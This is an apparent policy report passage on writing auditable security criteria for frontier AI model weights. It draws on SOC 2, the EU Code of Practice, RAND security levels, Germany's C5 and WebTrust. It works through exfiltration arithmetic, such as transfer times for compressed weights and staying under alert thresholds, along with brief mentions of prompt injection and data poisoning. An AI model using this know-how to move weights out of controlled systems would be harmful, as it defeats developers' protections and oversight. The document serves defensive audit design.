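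Two other government projects have a broader aim. NIST is writing a Cyber AI Profile, and Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the overlays as complementing it with more guidance on implementation. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and intended to help create a global standard of baseline requirements. Its introduction gives data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) as examples of risks that set AI apart from other software. A baseline for every AI product is unlikely to be strict enough for frontier weights. NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency and the UK's cyber agency do not appear to have issued anything more specific on weights in 2026.

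### Which texts an auditor could use

The answers to three questions largely determine how useful each text would be as a source of criteria:

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Measures or only a goal? | Does it specify an attacker? | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Goal only | Internal and external parties, with no level of skill | Developer describes its use of third parties |
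| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Goal only, in California's words | Same as California | Regulator could add rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code that supports a binding law | Measures, with alternatives allowed | Non-state attackers, insiders and others the developer expects | External reviews if internal expertise is inadequate; available reports go to the AI Office |
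| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Guidance | Measures, mainly for organizations that run other companies' models | No particular class | Recommends external audits and penetration tests |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Draft guidance | Goal with example measures | Developer assesses attackers, including insiders | Encourages auditors, but does not direct them to weight security in particular |
| NIST overlays | In preparation | None yet for developers | None yet | None yet |

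None of these texts could go into an examination unchanged, but the EU Code comes closest. Its registry of weights, 256-bit encryption, six-monthly access checks and background checks are specific enough to need only light editing, while its limits on people and output need numbers. A regulator already expects the Code's signatories to account for these measures, so a developer would not be doing the work only for its auditor.

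The joint guidance's advice on isolated storage could be used in the criteria once its terms were defined. AI 800-1 is too general to serve as criteria, though its recommendations on two-party control and halting development would be worth rewriting in stricter form. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also too general. Under those laws, an auditor would in practice be examining the developer's own framework, so the developer would determine how strict the examination was.

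There are reasons for the laws to be much vaguer than the voluntary texts. A legislature that set a maximum number of people with access to the weights, or required a type of encryption, would have to amend the law whenever the technology changed. It would also have to choose between experts, who disagreed when RAND asked them about these limits. But the vagueness lets a developer obey either state's law without meeting any particular standard of weight security. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the framework to also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a widely accepted set of weight security requirements existed, a developer would find it harder to leave it out of the framework without an explanation.

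### Whether a regulator would accept a SOC 2 report

No authority responsible for these texts appears to have said it would accept a SOC 2 report as evidence of weight security. Neither SB 53's section on frameworks nor the EU Code's security provisions mention SOC 2. Governments rely on similar reports elsewhere, as Germany does with its criteria for cloud services, so the lack of a statement is probably due more to the newness of the subject than to any objection to using accountants.

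The EU has the clearest use for such a report, since signatories of the Code must give the AI Office any available reports from independent security reviews. The AI Office doesn't have to rely on them, however, and could decide despite a clean opinion that the Security Goal was too modest and ask for more. Even a report that satisfied the AI Office on every measure in Appendix 4 would not prove compliance with the AI Act, because following the Code does not prove compliance. Appendix 4 also sets no qualifications for security reviewers, so a developer would benefit from asking the AI Office beforehand whether an accounting firm with suitable specialists would count.

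Developers have also promised outside audits without being legally required to. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with President Trump that sets out an arrangement familiar to accountants. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to receive the results.

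The controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems. Mascellino does not list weight theft among the subjects covered, and the accord creates no regulatory requirement. A company could reasonably extend the external audit to weights, since none of the monitoring that the accord calls for would cover a stolen model. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to decide what such an audit should test.

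## Turning a security requirement into something an auditor can test

Anyone adapting RAND's lists or the EU Code for an examination has to rewrite them so that two competent auditors examining the same developer would reach much the same conclusion. That mostly means settling details that a guide can leave open, such as whether a backup counts as a copy of the weights. The attestation standards set tests for the rewritten criteria, and an auditor should not take on the work if the criteria fail.

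### Five tests for a criterion

PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older AICPA standard that the audit board still maintains, lists four attributes of suitable criteria: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. The criteria must also be available to the people who use the report. Linford & Company's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* gives the same four attributes for the AICPA's newer standard. Applied to the theft of weights, the tests work roughly like this:

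| Test | Meaning | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criterion bears on the subject of the examination | "Every account that can read the weights requires a hardware security key." | "The developer compares each stored model with its original checksum once a year." (This detects tampering, not copying.) |
| Objectivity | The criterion is free from bias | "Any copy without a recorded approval counts as unauthorized." | "A copy counts as unauthorized if the developer concludes that it harmed the company." |
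| Measurability | Competent people who apply it get reasonably consistent results | "No more than 20 people have permission to copy the weights." | "Only a small number of trusted people can copy the weights." |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that would change the conclusion | "The developer encrypts every stored copy, including backups and copies saved during training." | "The developer encrypts the copies on its production servers." |
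| Availability | The report's readers can see the criterion | "The developer installs critical updates within three days," printed in the report | "The developer installs critical updates within the time set by its internal policy," when readers cannot see the policy |

A criterion can be measurable without a number. The PCAOB accepts qualitative measurement and expects auditors to disagree occasionally, because the work involves judgment. For example, anyone with an organization chart can check that "neither approver reports to the other." The limit of 20 people is ambiguous even though it has a number, because an administrator without permission to copy the weights may be able to grant it to herself in a minute. The criterion should specify whether she counts.

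None of the tests covers how strict a requirement is. A limit of 2,000 people is as easy to measure as a limit of 20. PCAOB notes that one subject can have several suitable sets of criteria. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases. An auditor could perhaps reject a very loose limit as irrelevant, because ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes relevant criteria as those that lead to conclusions that help readers make decisions. But RAND's security experts could not agree on how many people should have access, and an accountant isn't qualified to settle the question, so whoever writes the criteria has to decide how strict they should be.

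According to ICAEW, a law is probably too vague to use as criteria if two materially different versions of the same thing could both count as properly prepared under it. SB 53's clause on weights fails this check. ICAEW's remedy is for management to write down how it has applied the law and why, and for the auditor to refer to both the law and this explanation in the opinion. Under SB 53, the developer's published framework already contains much of this explanation, so the remedy would make the examination possible without making it stricter.

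A developer cannot solve the problem of vague criteria by asking an accountant for a review instead of an examination. A review involves less work and gives only limited assurance, but the PCAOB applies the same tests to the criteria for both.

### What the issuer's standing changes

How much testing the auditor has to do to establish that criteria are suitable depends on who issued them. The trust services criteria need none, because they come from a body the AICPA has designated, and the AICPA treats criteria from such bodies as suitable by definition.

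A weaker presumption applies to other groups of experts that follow due process, which includes publishing a draft for public comment. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily consider these groups' criteria suitable. The auditor must evaluate criteria from anyone else against the four attributes, including criteria written by the developer itself or by an industry association that did not publish a draft for comment.

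RAND's lists probably belong in the last group, because RAND wrote them for a research report, not as a standard. NIST has published two drafts of AI 800-1 for comment, so a final version would have a better claim to the presumption. But AI 800-1 is harder to test, because it tells developers to reduce the risk of theft "sufficiently," while RAND suggests a maximum of 20 people who may make copies.

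However, ICAEW says that this presumption holds only in the absence of signs to the contrary, and that auditors should still consider whether established criteria suit the report's readers. It does not regard even the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as suitable until someone has converted it into control objectives for the particular company. AI 800-1 would need the same conversion.

The developer chooses the criteria and, according to Linford & Company, the party that hires the auditor has to assert that they are suitable. The auditor then assesses whether they are. For weight requirements, the auditor would go through the text line by line, asking what evidence would show a failure and whether another firm would interpret that evidence the same way. An auditor can refuse a criterion that can't be measured, but has much weaker grounds for refusing one that is merely lenient.

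The AICPA could avoid all this by putting weight requirements into the trust services criteria, which it is now revising. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that comments are open until January 15, 2027, and that the new version would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. The draft covers AI topics including governance, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data, but Umesh does not mention weight theft. The AI topics are new "points of focus," which describe important characteristics of a criterion. Under the current rules, nobody has to assess whether a company has addressed each one. A point of focus on weight theft would therefore help an auditor who wanted to examine the risk, but it would not oblige a developer to address it.

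### An opinion on measures, not on attackers

Suppose a developer wants an opinion that it has reached SL3, the RAND level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. Auditors could not consistently measure its security against the criterion "The developer's systems would probably withstand an attack by a cybercrime syndicate," even though this is what a regulator wants to know. One auditor might take "probably" to mean 51% and another 95%, and neither would know how many attacks to assume or over what period.

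More exact wording wouldn't make the criterion testable. A requirement that the chance of theft stay below 10% over two years would be clear, but there is no accepted method for estimating that chance. A year without a known theft proves little, because nobody may have tried to steal the weights or a theft may have gone unnoticed.

A prediction of what a syndicate could achieve is harder to test than a financial forecast, though accountants examine forecasts and both are uncertain. The PCAOB accepts that "soft information" such as a forecast has a wider range of reasonable estimates than hard data. But a revenue forecast is calculated from assumptions about prices and sales and can be compared with actual revenue a year later, whereas a developer rarely finds out what a syndicate would have achieved if it had attacked.

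A criterion that requires a fixed list of measures can pass the tests. It might read, "Throughout the period, the developer had in place every measure in the attached list, version 1.2." Each measure on the list must also pass the tests, so RAND's "frequent" sweeps for intruders and listening devices would need a specified interval.

The examination should also cover every relevant requirement on the list. AICPA considers the criteria for a category such as privacy complete only if the engagement addresses all of them, except those that are not relevant to the service. For example, a company that never collects personal information directly from people can leave out the criterion on collecting it. Weight requirements could follow the same rule. A developer that never moves weights on physical disks could mark the requirement for tamper-evident packaging as not applicable, but it could not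 drop the requirement for two-person approval merely because it was inconvenient.

The auditor's conclusion then covers only the list. There is a precedent for this in the defense industry. PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* deals with contractors that adopted six principles of business ethics and filled in a yearly questionnaire about their policies. An accountant could examine whether the policies behind the answers had been in operation. The opinion expressly did not cover whether those policies had worked well enough to make employees obey the code of conduct, or whether the company had complied with procurement law.

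An auditor of weight security would go further than this in one respect, because a type 2 examination tests how well each control operated. But a similar disclaimer would still be useful, stating that the auditor did not evaluate whether the measures would prevent theft by any class of attacker. Naming the list in the opinion would also be safer than using the label "SL3." Many readers would take the label as a claim about protection against syndicates, and ICAEW expects criteria to produce conclusions that readers will not interpret in significantly different ways.

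### Requiring a realistic attack

The weakness of a list is that a developer can have every measure on it and still be easy to rob. A criterion can address this by requiring someone to try. The figures here and in the three criteria further on are illustrative:

> At least once every 12 months, a qualified outside team spends at least 200 person-days trying to remove a dummy file from the systems that store the weights. The team starts with an ordinary employee's credentials and rates the severity of each weakness it finds. The developer fixes every critical weakness within 30 days, and the team confirms the fix.

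"Qualified" needs a definition, such as a team whose leader has run at least three similar tests and none of whose members has worked for the developer in the past two years. An auditor can then check the contract, the team's time records, and the date of each finding and fix. If the team reported a critical weakness on May 4 and the developer fixed it on June 20, the fix took 47 days and the auditor would report an exception, meaning that a control did not work as it should. The team has to rate the weaknesses because a developer that rated its own could downgrade a critical one to moderate on day 29 to avoid missing the deadline.

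However, the developer would pass even if the team stole the dummy file at every attempt, as long as the fixes arrived on time. The criteria could require the team to fail, but this would reward a developer for hiring a weaker team. It seems better to set no pass mark and have the report state whether the team got the file out, how long it took and what help it had.

Even an excellent red team can't bribe or threaten an engineer, or spend three years getting a member hired, so those attacks go untested. If the team fails to break in, that is evidence only about attackers with similar skills and a similar budget. That evidence goes out of date quickly as AI models improve, so the criteria could also require automated attacks every month, which would cost little.

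The auditor would also have to decide how far to trust the team's findings. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, the AICPA's draft standard for examinations has new requirements for using the work of a specialist hired by management, or information that someone else has reported on. One of these requirements would probably cover an outside attack team's findings.

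### Two approvals before anyone reads the weights

RAND's SL3 list requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights. Since a person who can read the whole file can usually copy it, the criterion below applies to reading:

> No person can read the full weights of a covered model until two other people on the approvers' list have approved the request. Each approval names the person, the model and the purpose, and expires within 12 hours. The rule has no exceptions for administrators or emergencies.

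The phrase "two other people" prevents requesters from approving their own requests. The rule needs to mention administrators because they can often bypass ordinary permissions. It covers only people because the software that answers customers' questions reads the weights constantly. A companion criterion should require two approvals before anyone installs or changes that software. Otherwise, a thief could modify it to send the weights elsewhere.

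The control could be an access system that issues a temporary key only after recording both approvals, and storage servers that accept no other key. To test the design, the auditor would inspect the settings and watch staff attempt requests that should fail: one with a single approval, one where the requester approves her own request, and one where the same person gives both approvals from two accounts.

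To test how the control operated, the auditor needs a list of every time someone read the weights. The list should come from the storage servers, because the access system's own records would miss anyone who bypassed it, which is what the auditor is looking for. According to Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's draft would require auditors in an examination to obtain evidence that such information is accurate and complete.

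Random sampling is a poor way to test whether every access to the weights was approved. If people read the weights in 4,000 sessions during the year and one session had no approval, an auditor who checks 25 sessions at random has a 0.6% chance of picking it. Sampling is good at finding a control that fails regularly, but a thief needs only one session. The auditor should therefore match all 4,000 sessions to their approvals by computer, which takes little work if the developer keeps both sets of records in a usable form. The criteria could require the developer to keep them that way.

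A reportable exception might read: "On March 14, during an outage of the access system, one administrator read the weights of a covered model for 40 minutes with one approval." The auditor would then have to judge its seriousness. For the defense questionnaire, PCAOB tells accountants to consider the nature, causes and patterns of such failures and how widespread they are. One missing approval in 4,000 would be trivial in most audits, but here the 40 minutes of access to the weights matter more than the percentage of approvals missed.

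The auditor may also find that a control works as described but does not meet the criterion. In one of PCAOB's examples, a contractor answered that it told employees what happened after they reported misconduct. It did this mainly by handing out newspaper articles and press releases about violations it had reported to the government. The accountant considered this insufficient because employees would learn nothing about the other reports, and excluded that answer from an otherwise clean opinion. A developer whose second "approver" was a program that approved every request would deserve the same treatment.

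### A limit on where the weights are

> The developer keeps copies of covered weights only on systems listed in its weight register, at no more than four sites. A copy includes any backup, compressed version or version saved during training, and any fragments that together exceed 1% of the weights. The developer deletes any other copy within 24 hours of finding it.

Most of the effort goes into the definitions. A "site" could be one building inside a guarded perimeter or a cloud provider's whole region, which may contain many data centers. If the criteria don't specify which, a developer could report 60 buildings as four sites. The words "together exceed" are needed because a limit of 1% per fragment would allow someone to keep the entire model in 120 pieces.

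A developer could enforce the limit with two controls. The key management system would release encryption keys only to registered machines, so a stray encrypted copy would be useless. A weekly scan would search all systems other than the registered machines for files that look like weights.

The auditor should check that the register is accurate and complete. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries and confirms that the systems exist and are where the developer says they are. To test completeness, the auditor searches cloud bills, backup catalogues and the log of requests for encryption keys for systems and sites that should be in the register but aren't. The auditor can also ask the developer to put a dummy weight file on an unregistered server, without warning the team that runs the scan, and see whether the next scan finds it.

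An exception might read: "On May 6, the weekly scan found a backup of a covered model on an unregistered server. The backup had been there since April 2." The April date shows that four earlier scans missed the file, and the auditor would want to know why. With only the discovery date, the scan would seem to have worked.

A scan that recognizes weights by file type or size will miss a copy that someone has renamed, split up or encrypted with a private key. If the tests find no problems, the auditor can conclude that the controls over registered copies worked and that a reasonable search found no other copies, but not that no others exist.

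### A cap on outbound data

The trust services criteria already cover data leaving a system. CC6.7, as reproduced on the web page *SOC2 Controls*, calls for a company to restrict the "transmission, movement, and removal of information" to authorized users and processes, to meet its objectives. It sets no numerical limit. A cap on the amount of data leaving the system adds one, and choosing that number takes some arithmetic.

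The time a thief needs to send out a model is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each is a 2-terabyte file, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

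But a thief with access to the servers can compress the file before sending it. The table therefore includes a copy at four bits per parameter and one at a tenth of the original size. RAND recommends assuming that compression can shrink the file at least tenfold.

| Copy of the illustrative model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
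| Compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| One-tenth of the original size | 0.2 terabytes | Under 3 minutes | 1.9 days |

Suppose the developer caps the connection at 10 megabits a second and its staff review outbound traffic once a week. This looks adequate if the thief takes the original file, because staff would have at least two chances to notice the theft before it was complete. But a thief who took the four-bit copy could start just after one review and finish two days before the next. Compression would therefore change the conclusion, so a criterion that doesn't mention it is incomplete under the attestation standards. Such a criterion also leaves each company to decide whether to account for compression. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* describes the same effect in sustainability reporting, where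 some criteria don't specify whether to present earlier years for comparison, and the results are inconsistent.

A better criterion sets the time and lets the speed follow from it:

> In every 24-hour period, total outbound traffic from the systems that hold a covered model, across all connections, stays low enough that sending out a copy of the model at four bits per parameter would take at least 90 days.

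For the illustrative model, this allows about 5.6 gigabytes a day, or an average of half a megabit a second. A smaller model automatically gets a lower cap. The four-bit figure will need revision if compression improves, so the criteria should state the date it was set.

Counting all connections together matters because 20 connections at 10 megabits a second each would transfer the four-bit copy out in less than six hours. The 24-hour period also matters, because a monthly average of 10 megabits a second would allow 3.2 terabytes a month, and a thief could take the whole uncompressed model in one 27-minute burst without exceeding it.

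Half a megabit a second carries roughly 10,000 words of English text a second, enough for perhaps a thousand simultaneous conversations. A developer with millions of users would need more, so it could keep the 90-day cap on its research and training systems, where the unreleased models are, and accept a looser one on the servers that face customers. The report should then state how many days the looser cap allows.

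The control would be a device at the edge of the protected network that counts outgoing data and blocks further transfers once the limit is reached. To test it, the auditor could have staff send dummy data until the device cuts them off. The auditor would also compare the device's counters with an independent record, such as the cloud provider's bills for outgoing traffic, and check who changed the settings during the year.

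Exceptions seem most likely to come from changes to the settings. One might read, "On August 3, an engineer raised the limit to 10 gigabits a second to move data between sites and restored it six hours later." The report should give the hours, because a percentage would be misleading. A cap that worked for 99.9% of the year was off for almost nine hours, long enough at 10 gigabits a second to send out the original 2-terabyte file 19 times.

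A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the criterion is useful only alongside building security and controls on removable storage.

### When the criteria would help a thief

Secrecy matters mainly for alert thresholds, the timing of inspections, the addresses of sites and the names of security products. Suppose a developer has no hard cap and relies on an alert that goes off at 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who knows the threshold can send out 49 gigabytes a day and have the four-bit copy in just over ten days without setting off the alert. A hard cap slows the thief down even if the thief knows the limit. Two-person approval and encryption also keep most of their value when everyone knows about them.

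Readers of the report still need access to the criteria. PCAOB lets a company publish the criteria or include them in its assertion, and lets the auditor print them in the report. If only certain parties have access to the criteria, the auditor must restrict the report to those parties. The defense contractors' questionnaire was not generally available, so PCAOB said the accountant should normally restrict the report unless the contractor attached the criteria.

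One solution is to publish the criteria and keep the sensitive values in an annex for the report's permitted readers. The public text might require the developer to investigate, within an hour, "any transfer above the threshold in Annex B". This suits a SOC 2 report, which already has a limited readership. But the public could not tell whether the threshold was one gigabyte or a thousand.

Publishing only an upper limit on the secret value would remove most of that problem. The criteria could state that the threshold must be no higher than 10 gigabytes a day, while the developer's actual setting, perhaps 3 gigabytes, appears only in the restricted report. A thief who read the criteria would then learn only the upper limit. This is probably the best arrangement for most model-weight requirements.

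The other solution is to share the full text only with developers, auditors and regulators. The PCAOB allows criteria that are appropriate only for parties who helped establish them or can be presumed to understand them. Restricting the text makes sense for defenses against state attackers, because the list of measures would itself show which attacks its drafters had anticipated and which they had missed.

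Criteria that nobody outside the group can read have not had public comment, so they don't get the presumption of suitability that due process brings, and each auditor has to evaluate them from scratch. Outside researchers also can't point out gaps, such as a failure to account for compression. And a developer could announce that it had met a secret standard that journalists and most legislators couldn't assess.

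## Who could write and maintain the criteria

Nobody has yet published security requirements for model weights that an auditor could adopt unchanged. Whoever writes them has to understand how frontier developers run their systems, know what attackers can do, stay independent of the companies under examination and revise the text quickly. Auditors also have to accept the result. No candidate does well on all of this, so several will probably have to share the work.

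### Five possible authors

The AICPA could write the requirements through its Assurance Services Executive Committee (ASEC), which issues the trust services criteria. An industry body could write them instead, as the Cloud Security Alliance and HITRUST do for their own frameworks. Other candidates are a government agency such as NIST, a research group such as RAND or the SL5 Task Force, and the developer that wants the report.

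| Author | Knowledge of frontier systems | Threat intelligence | Independence from developers | Speed of revision | Standing with auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEC | Little of its own | None of its own | High | Slow | Strongest |
| Industry body | High if developers take part | Whatever members share | Depends on who pays and who votes | Fairly quick | Good if it publishes drafts for comment |
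| Government agency | Varies by agency | Best | High, unless it is also a large customer | Usually slow | Good after public comment |
| Research group | High | Some, from interviews | High for RAND, lower for the SL5 Task Force | Quick while funding lasts | Weak without public comment |
| The developer | Highest for its own systems | Attacks on itself | None | Quickest | Weakest |

ASEC's advantage is mostly procedural, because auditors can treat its criteria as suitable without further inquiry. But accountants aren't trained to decide whether 20 or 200 people should be able to copy a model. ASEC would have to recruit specialists, who would in effect write the most important criteria. The AICPA also represents the accountants who sell these examinations, and they have a financial interest in criteria that clients can meet.

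Threat intelligence matters most at the higher security levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on what stops ordinary criminals, so a drafter could write those requirements from public knowledge. Someone writing for SL4 needs to know which methods intelligence agencies use, and most of that is secret. But a government agency can base a rule on secret intelligence without revealing it. For example, it could tell developers to keep phones out of a server room, and an auditor could test compliance without learning which attack prompted the rule.

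Developers should supply evidence and comment on drafts, but somebody else should decide the criteria. Their engineers know which software reads the weights and what a cap on outgoing data would break. However, a company with a vote on a limit has a reason to vote for one it already meets. Developers' participation in the SL5 Task Force is less worrying, because SL5 is so far beyond current practice that no company could offer what it already does as the standard.

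### Germany's criteria for cloud and AI services

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has already written criteria for private auditors to use. It published the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5) in 2016 and a revised version in 2020.

BSI writes the criteria but does not choose the auditor or issue a certificate. A cloud provider hires an accounting firm, which examines the provider under an international attestation standard and reports either on the design of the controls at one date or on their operation over a period. The format is close enough to SOC 2 that a provider can have one firm do both examinations together.

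The 2020 version has about 120 criteria in 17 areas. Basic criteria set the minimum, and additional criteria serve customers who need more protection. The same division would suit SL3 and SL4. BSI also requires providers to disclose certain facts for which it sets no pass mark, such as where they process data and how they handle requests from investigators. Weight criteria could require similar disclosures where experts disagree about a limit. For example, a developer might have to state how many people can copy its weights without having to meet a maximum.

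Adoption became compulsory in stages. Under BSI's minimum standard, federal agencies were to expect C5 evidence from outside cloud providers. A 2024 law on digital health care then required a C5 report for health data that German hospitals, doctors and insurers process in the cloud. A type 1 report was enough from July 2024, and the law called for type 2 from July 2025. The voluntary catalogue became a legal condition for a whole sector in eight years, and BSI never had to enforce it on providers directly.

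BSI extended the method to AI in February 2021 with AIC4, a catalogue for cloud services that use machine learning. It builds on C5 and adds criteria on matters such as robustness, data quality, explainability and bias. AIC4 mostly covers whether an AI service behaves reliably, so it would add little protection against someone copying the model. The health care law does not require it, and it has attracted much less attention than C5. BSI wrote both catalogues, which suggests that a respected author isn't enough to get criteria adopted.

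A C5 report also does not rule out the theft of a small secret. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials, although Microsoft had C5 reports on its business cloud services. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016, had failed to retire it on schedule and still did not know how the hackers had obtained it. The key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, which may well have been outside the scope of the C5 reports. An examination could miss a forgotten copy of a model on a research server in the same way.

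### Certificate authorities and the browser makers

Certificate authorities also guard secrets that a thief needs to copy only once. They vouch for the identity of websites by signing each site's certificate with a private key. Browsers accept the certificate because they trust the authority, so a thief with the key could impersonate almost any website. The key is tiny, usually well under a few kilobytes.

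The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published WebTrust, a set of criteria for examining certificate authorities, in 2000. CPA Canada now runs the program. An accounting firm examines each authority every year, and the authority publishes the report. Several people must act together to use any of the authority's most important keys, and an auditor either watches the staff generate each of these keys or reviews a recording.

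Certificate authorities and browser makers, not accountants, write most of the technical rules behind WebTrust examinations. They negotiate the rules in a group called the CA/Browser Forum, where a new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the voting authorities and a majority of the voting browser makers. A WebTrust task force then turns the rules into audit criteria. The forum's baseline rules took effect in July 2012.

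Browser makers made the examinations compulsory without any law. Microsoft, Mozilla and others began to require an audit before their software would accept an authority's certificates, and an authority that the main browsers reject has almost nothing to sell. Browser makers can also overrule the forum. In 2019, the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to shorten the maximum validity period of certificates. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the authorities had to comply.

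The system has failed several times. In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on Gmail users in Iran. An accounting firm had certified DigiNotar under a European standard, the main alternative to WebTrust, but investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found outdated software, no antivirus protection on the servers they examined and a weak administrator password. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

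WebTrust auditors have missed problems too. Certificate authorities had agreed with browser makers to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an aging algorithm, after 2015. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese authority WoSign had kept issuing them and had backdated some to hide it. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the company. An auditor of model-weight security currently risks no comparable penalty from the people who rely on the report.

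Outsiders could catch WoSign because certificates are public. A false certificate is useful only if it reaches someone's browser, and certificate authorities now record new certificates in public logs that anyone can search. A thief who runs a stolen model in private leaves no such trace. Browser makers can use their own evidence to correct a poor audit, but readers of a report on weights would depend almost entirely on the auditor.

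Certificate authorities also have an easier job, because they can keep a key inside a small hardware device that signs certificates and never releases the key. A frontier developer has to load terabytes of weights onto many servers and let researchers change them. So WebTrust is a better model for dividing the work between authors than for the requirements.

### Stablecoins and the AICPA's own committee

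The AICPA showed in 2025, with stablecoins, that it will write criteria for a new subject before the law settles what companies must do. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises a steady value, typically one dollar, and holds cash or other assets to back it. On March 6, the AICPA announced that its Assurance Services Executive Committee (ASEC) had released criteria for presenting the tokens in circulation and the assets behind them, after asking the public for comment (AICPA 2025). According to CFO Dive, the document is 27 pages long and took roughly three years to produce.

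These criteria responded to reports that gave readers less information than they seemed to. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that the stablecoin issuer Tether had received much of its backing money on the morning of an accountant's check in 2017. Even a correct count of the money on that date would not show how much Tether held the day before. A type 1 examination of model-weight security has the same problem, since a developer could delete stray copies the day before it.

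The first part of ASEC's criteria, a narrow statement of facts, also concerned a single point in time. AICPA (2026) added a second part ten months later, in January 2026, covering controls over token operations. An ASEC project on weights could follow the same order, starting with a description of where the weights are and who can read them. But the controls matter more for weights, so the second part should follow soon.

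The AICPA cannot make anyone use its criteria. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to publish a monthly report on their reserves and have an accounting firm examine it, but does not name the AICPA's criteria. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has since urged regulators to use them in the rules under the act. AI developers have no such duty to commission an examination for model weights, so ASEC could spend three years on criteria that no developer adopts.

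ASEC has also written criteria that aren't specific to any industry. AICPA's *Criteria for describing a set of data and evaluating its integrity* (2024) covers a set from 2020 that helps a company define a body of data and evaluate its integrity, and calls these criteria suitable for that purpose. They would help establish that a weight file is complete and unaltered, but not that it has been kept secret. Still, ASEC does not have to wait for a revision of SOC 2 to write criteria for weights.

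### What the AICPA has done on AI

By early December 2026, the AICPA had started several projects on AI, but apparently none on protecting weights. The largest is the October draft revision of the trust services criteria. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the draft cuts the criteria from 61 to 50. The draft has no separate AI category or criterion. By one count, AI appears in the points of focus for 17 of the 50 criteria. Guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still in preparation.

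Some of the draft would help indirectly. A new criterion on disposing of confidential data would apply to old copies of a model if the developer had designated its weights as confidential. Under another change, companies would evaluate outside components, including AI models. This would protect a company from the models it buys but would not oblige the seller to protect the weights. RAND or a developer could still propose a point of focus on theft before the comment period closes.

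The AICPA is also revising the description criteria for SOC 2 reports. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the request for comment in November. This revision may be the easier improvement. If the criteria required AI developers to state whether their system boundary includes model weights, readers would no longer have to guess, and the AICPA would not have to set any security limits.

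For AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the AICPA is working with an outside author of standards, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies, audits and insures such agents. The assurance certification they announced in October combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Journal of Accountancy reports that they are still piloting it and expect a full launch in early 2027.

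AIUC-1 would be a poor source of weight criteria because it mainly covers what an agent does after a company deploys it. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls, covering risks such as unauthorized actions and manipulation through hidden instructions. However, the AICPA was willing to pair its own criteria with AIUC-1, a private company's standard, so it could presumably do the same with a set of weight requirements from elsewhere.

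The partnership also shows why an author's independence matters. Schellman describes AIUC's founders as experts from Anthropic, and says that more than 60 security leaders from large companies belong to the consortium around the standard. Former employees know the subject, and customers' security chiefs have good reason to want strict rules. But if AIUC wrote criteria for weights, Anthropic would be one of the first companies an auditor examined against them, so others should have the final say on the limits. An insurer has a financial reason to want criteria that prevent losses, but it would pay only for insured losses, and most of the damage from a stolen frontier model could fall on people with no policy.

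AIUC's schedule is worth copying. Companies keep their certification through quarterly attack exercises and an annual review of their controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard. Testing every three months suits model-weight security because attackers' abilities change within a year.

On December 2, the AICPA appointed Amy Pawlicki, who has spoken for it on SOC 2, to lead its AI alignment and coordination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*). "Alignment" here seems to mean coordinating the institute's AI work, not controlling the goals of AI models. The appointment makes Pawlicki an obvious person to approach for anyone proposing weight criteria, but it doesn't commit the AICPA to writing any.

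### RAND's options and the missing enforcer

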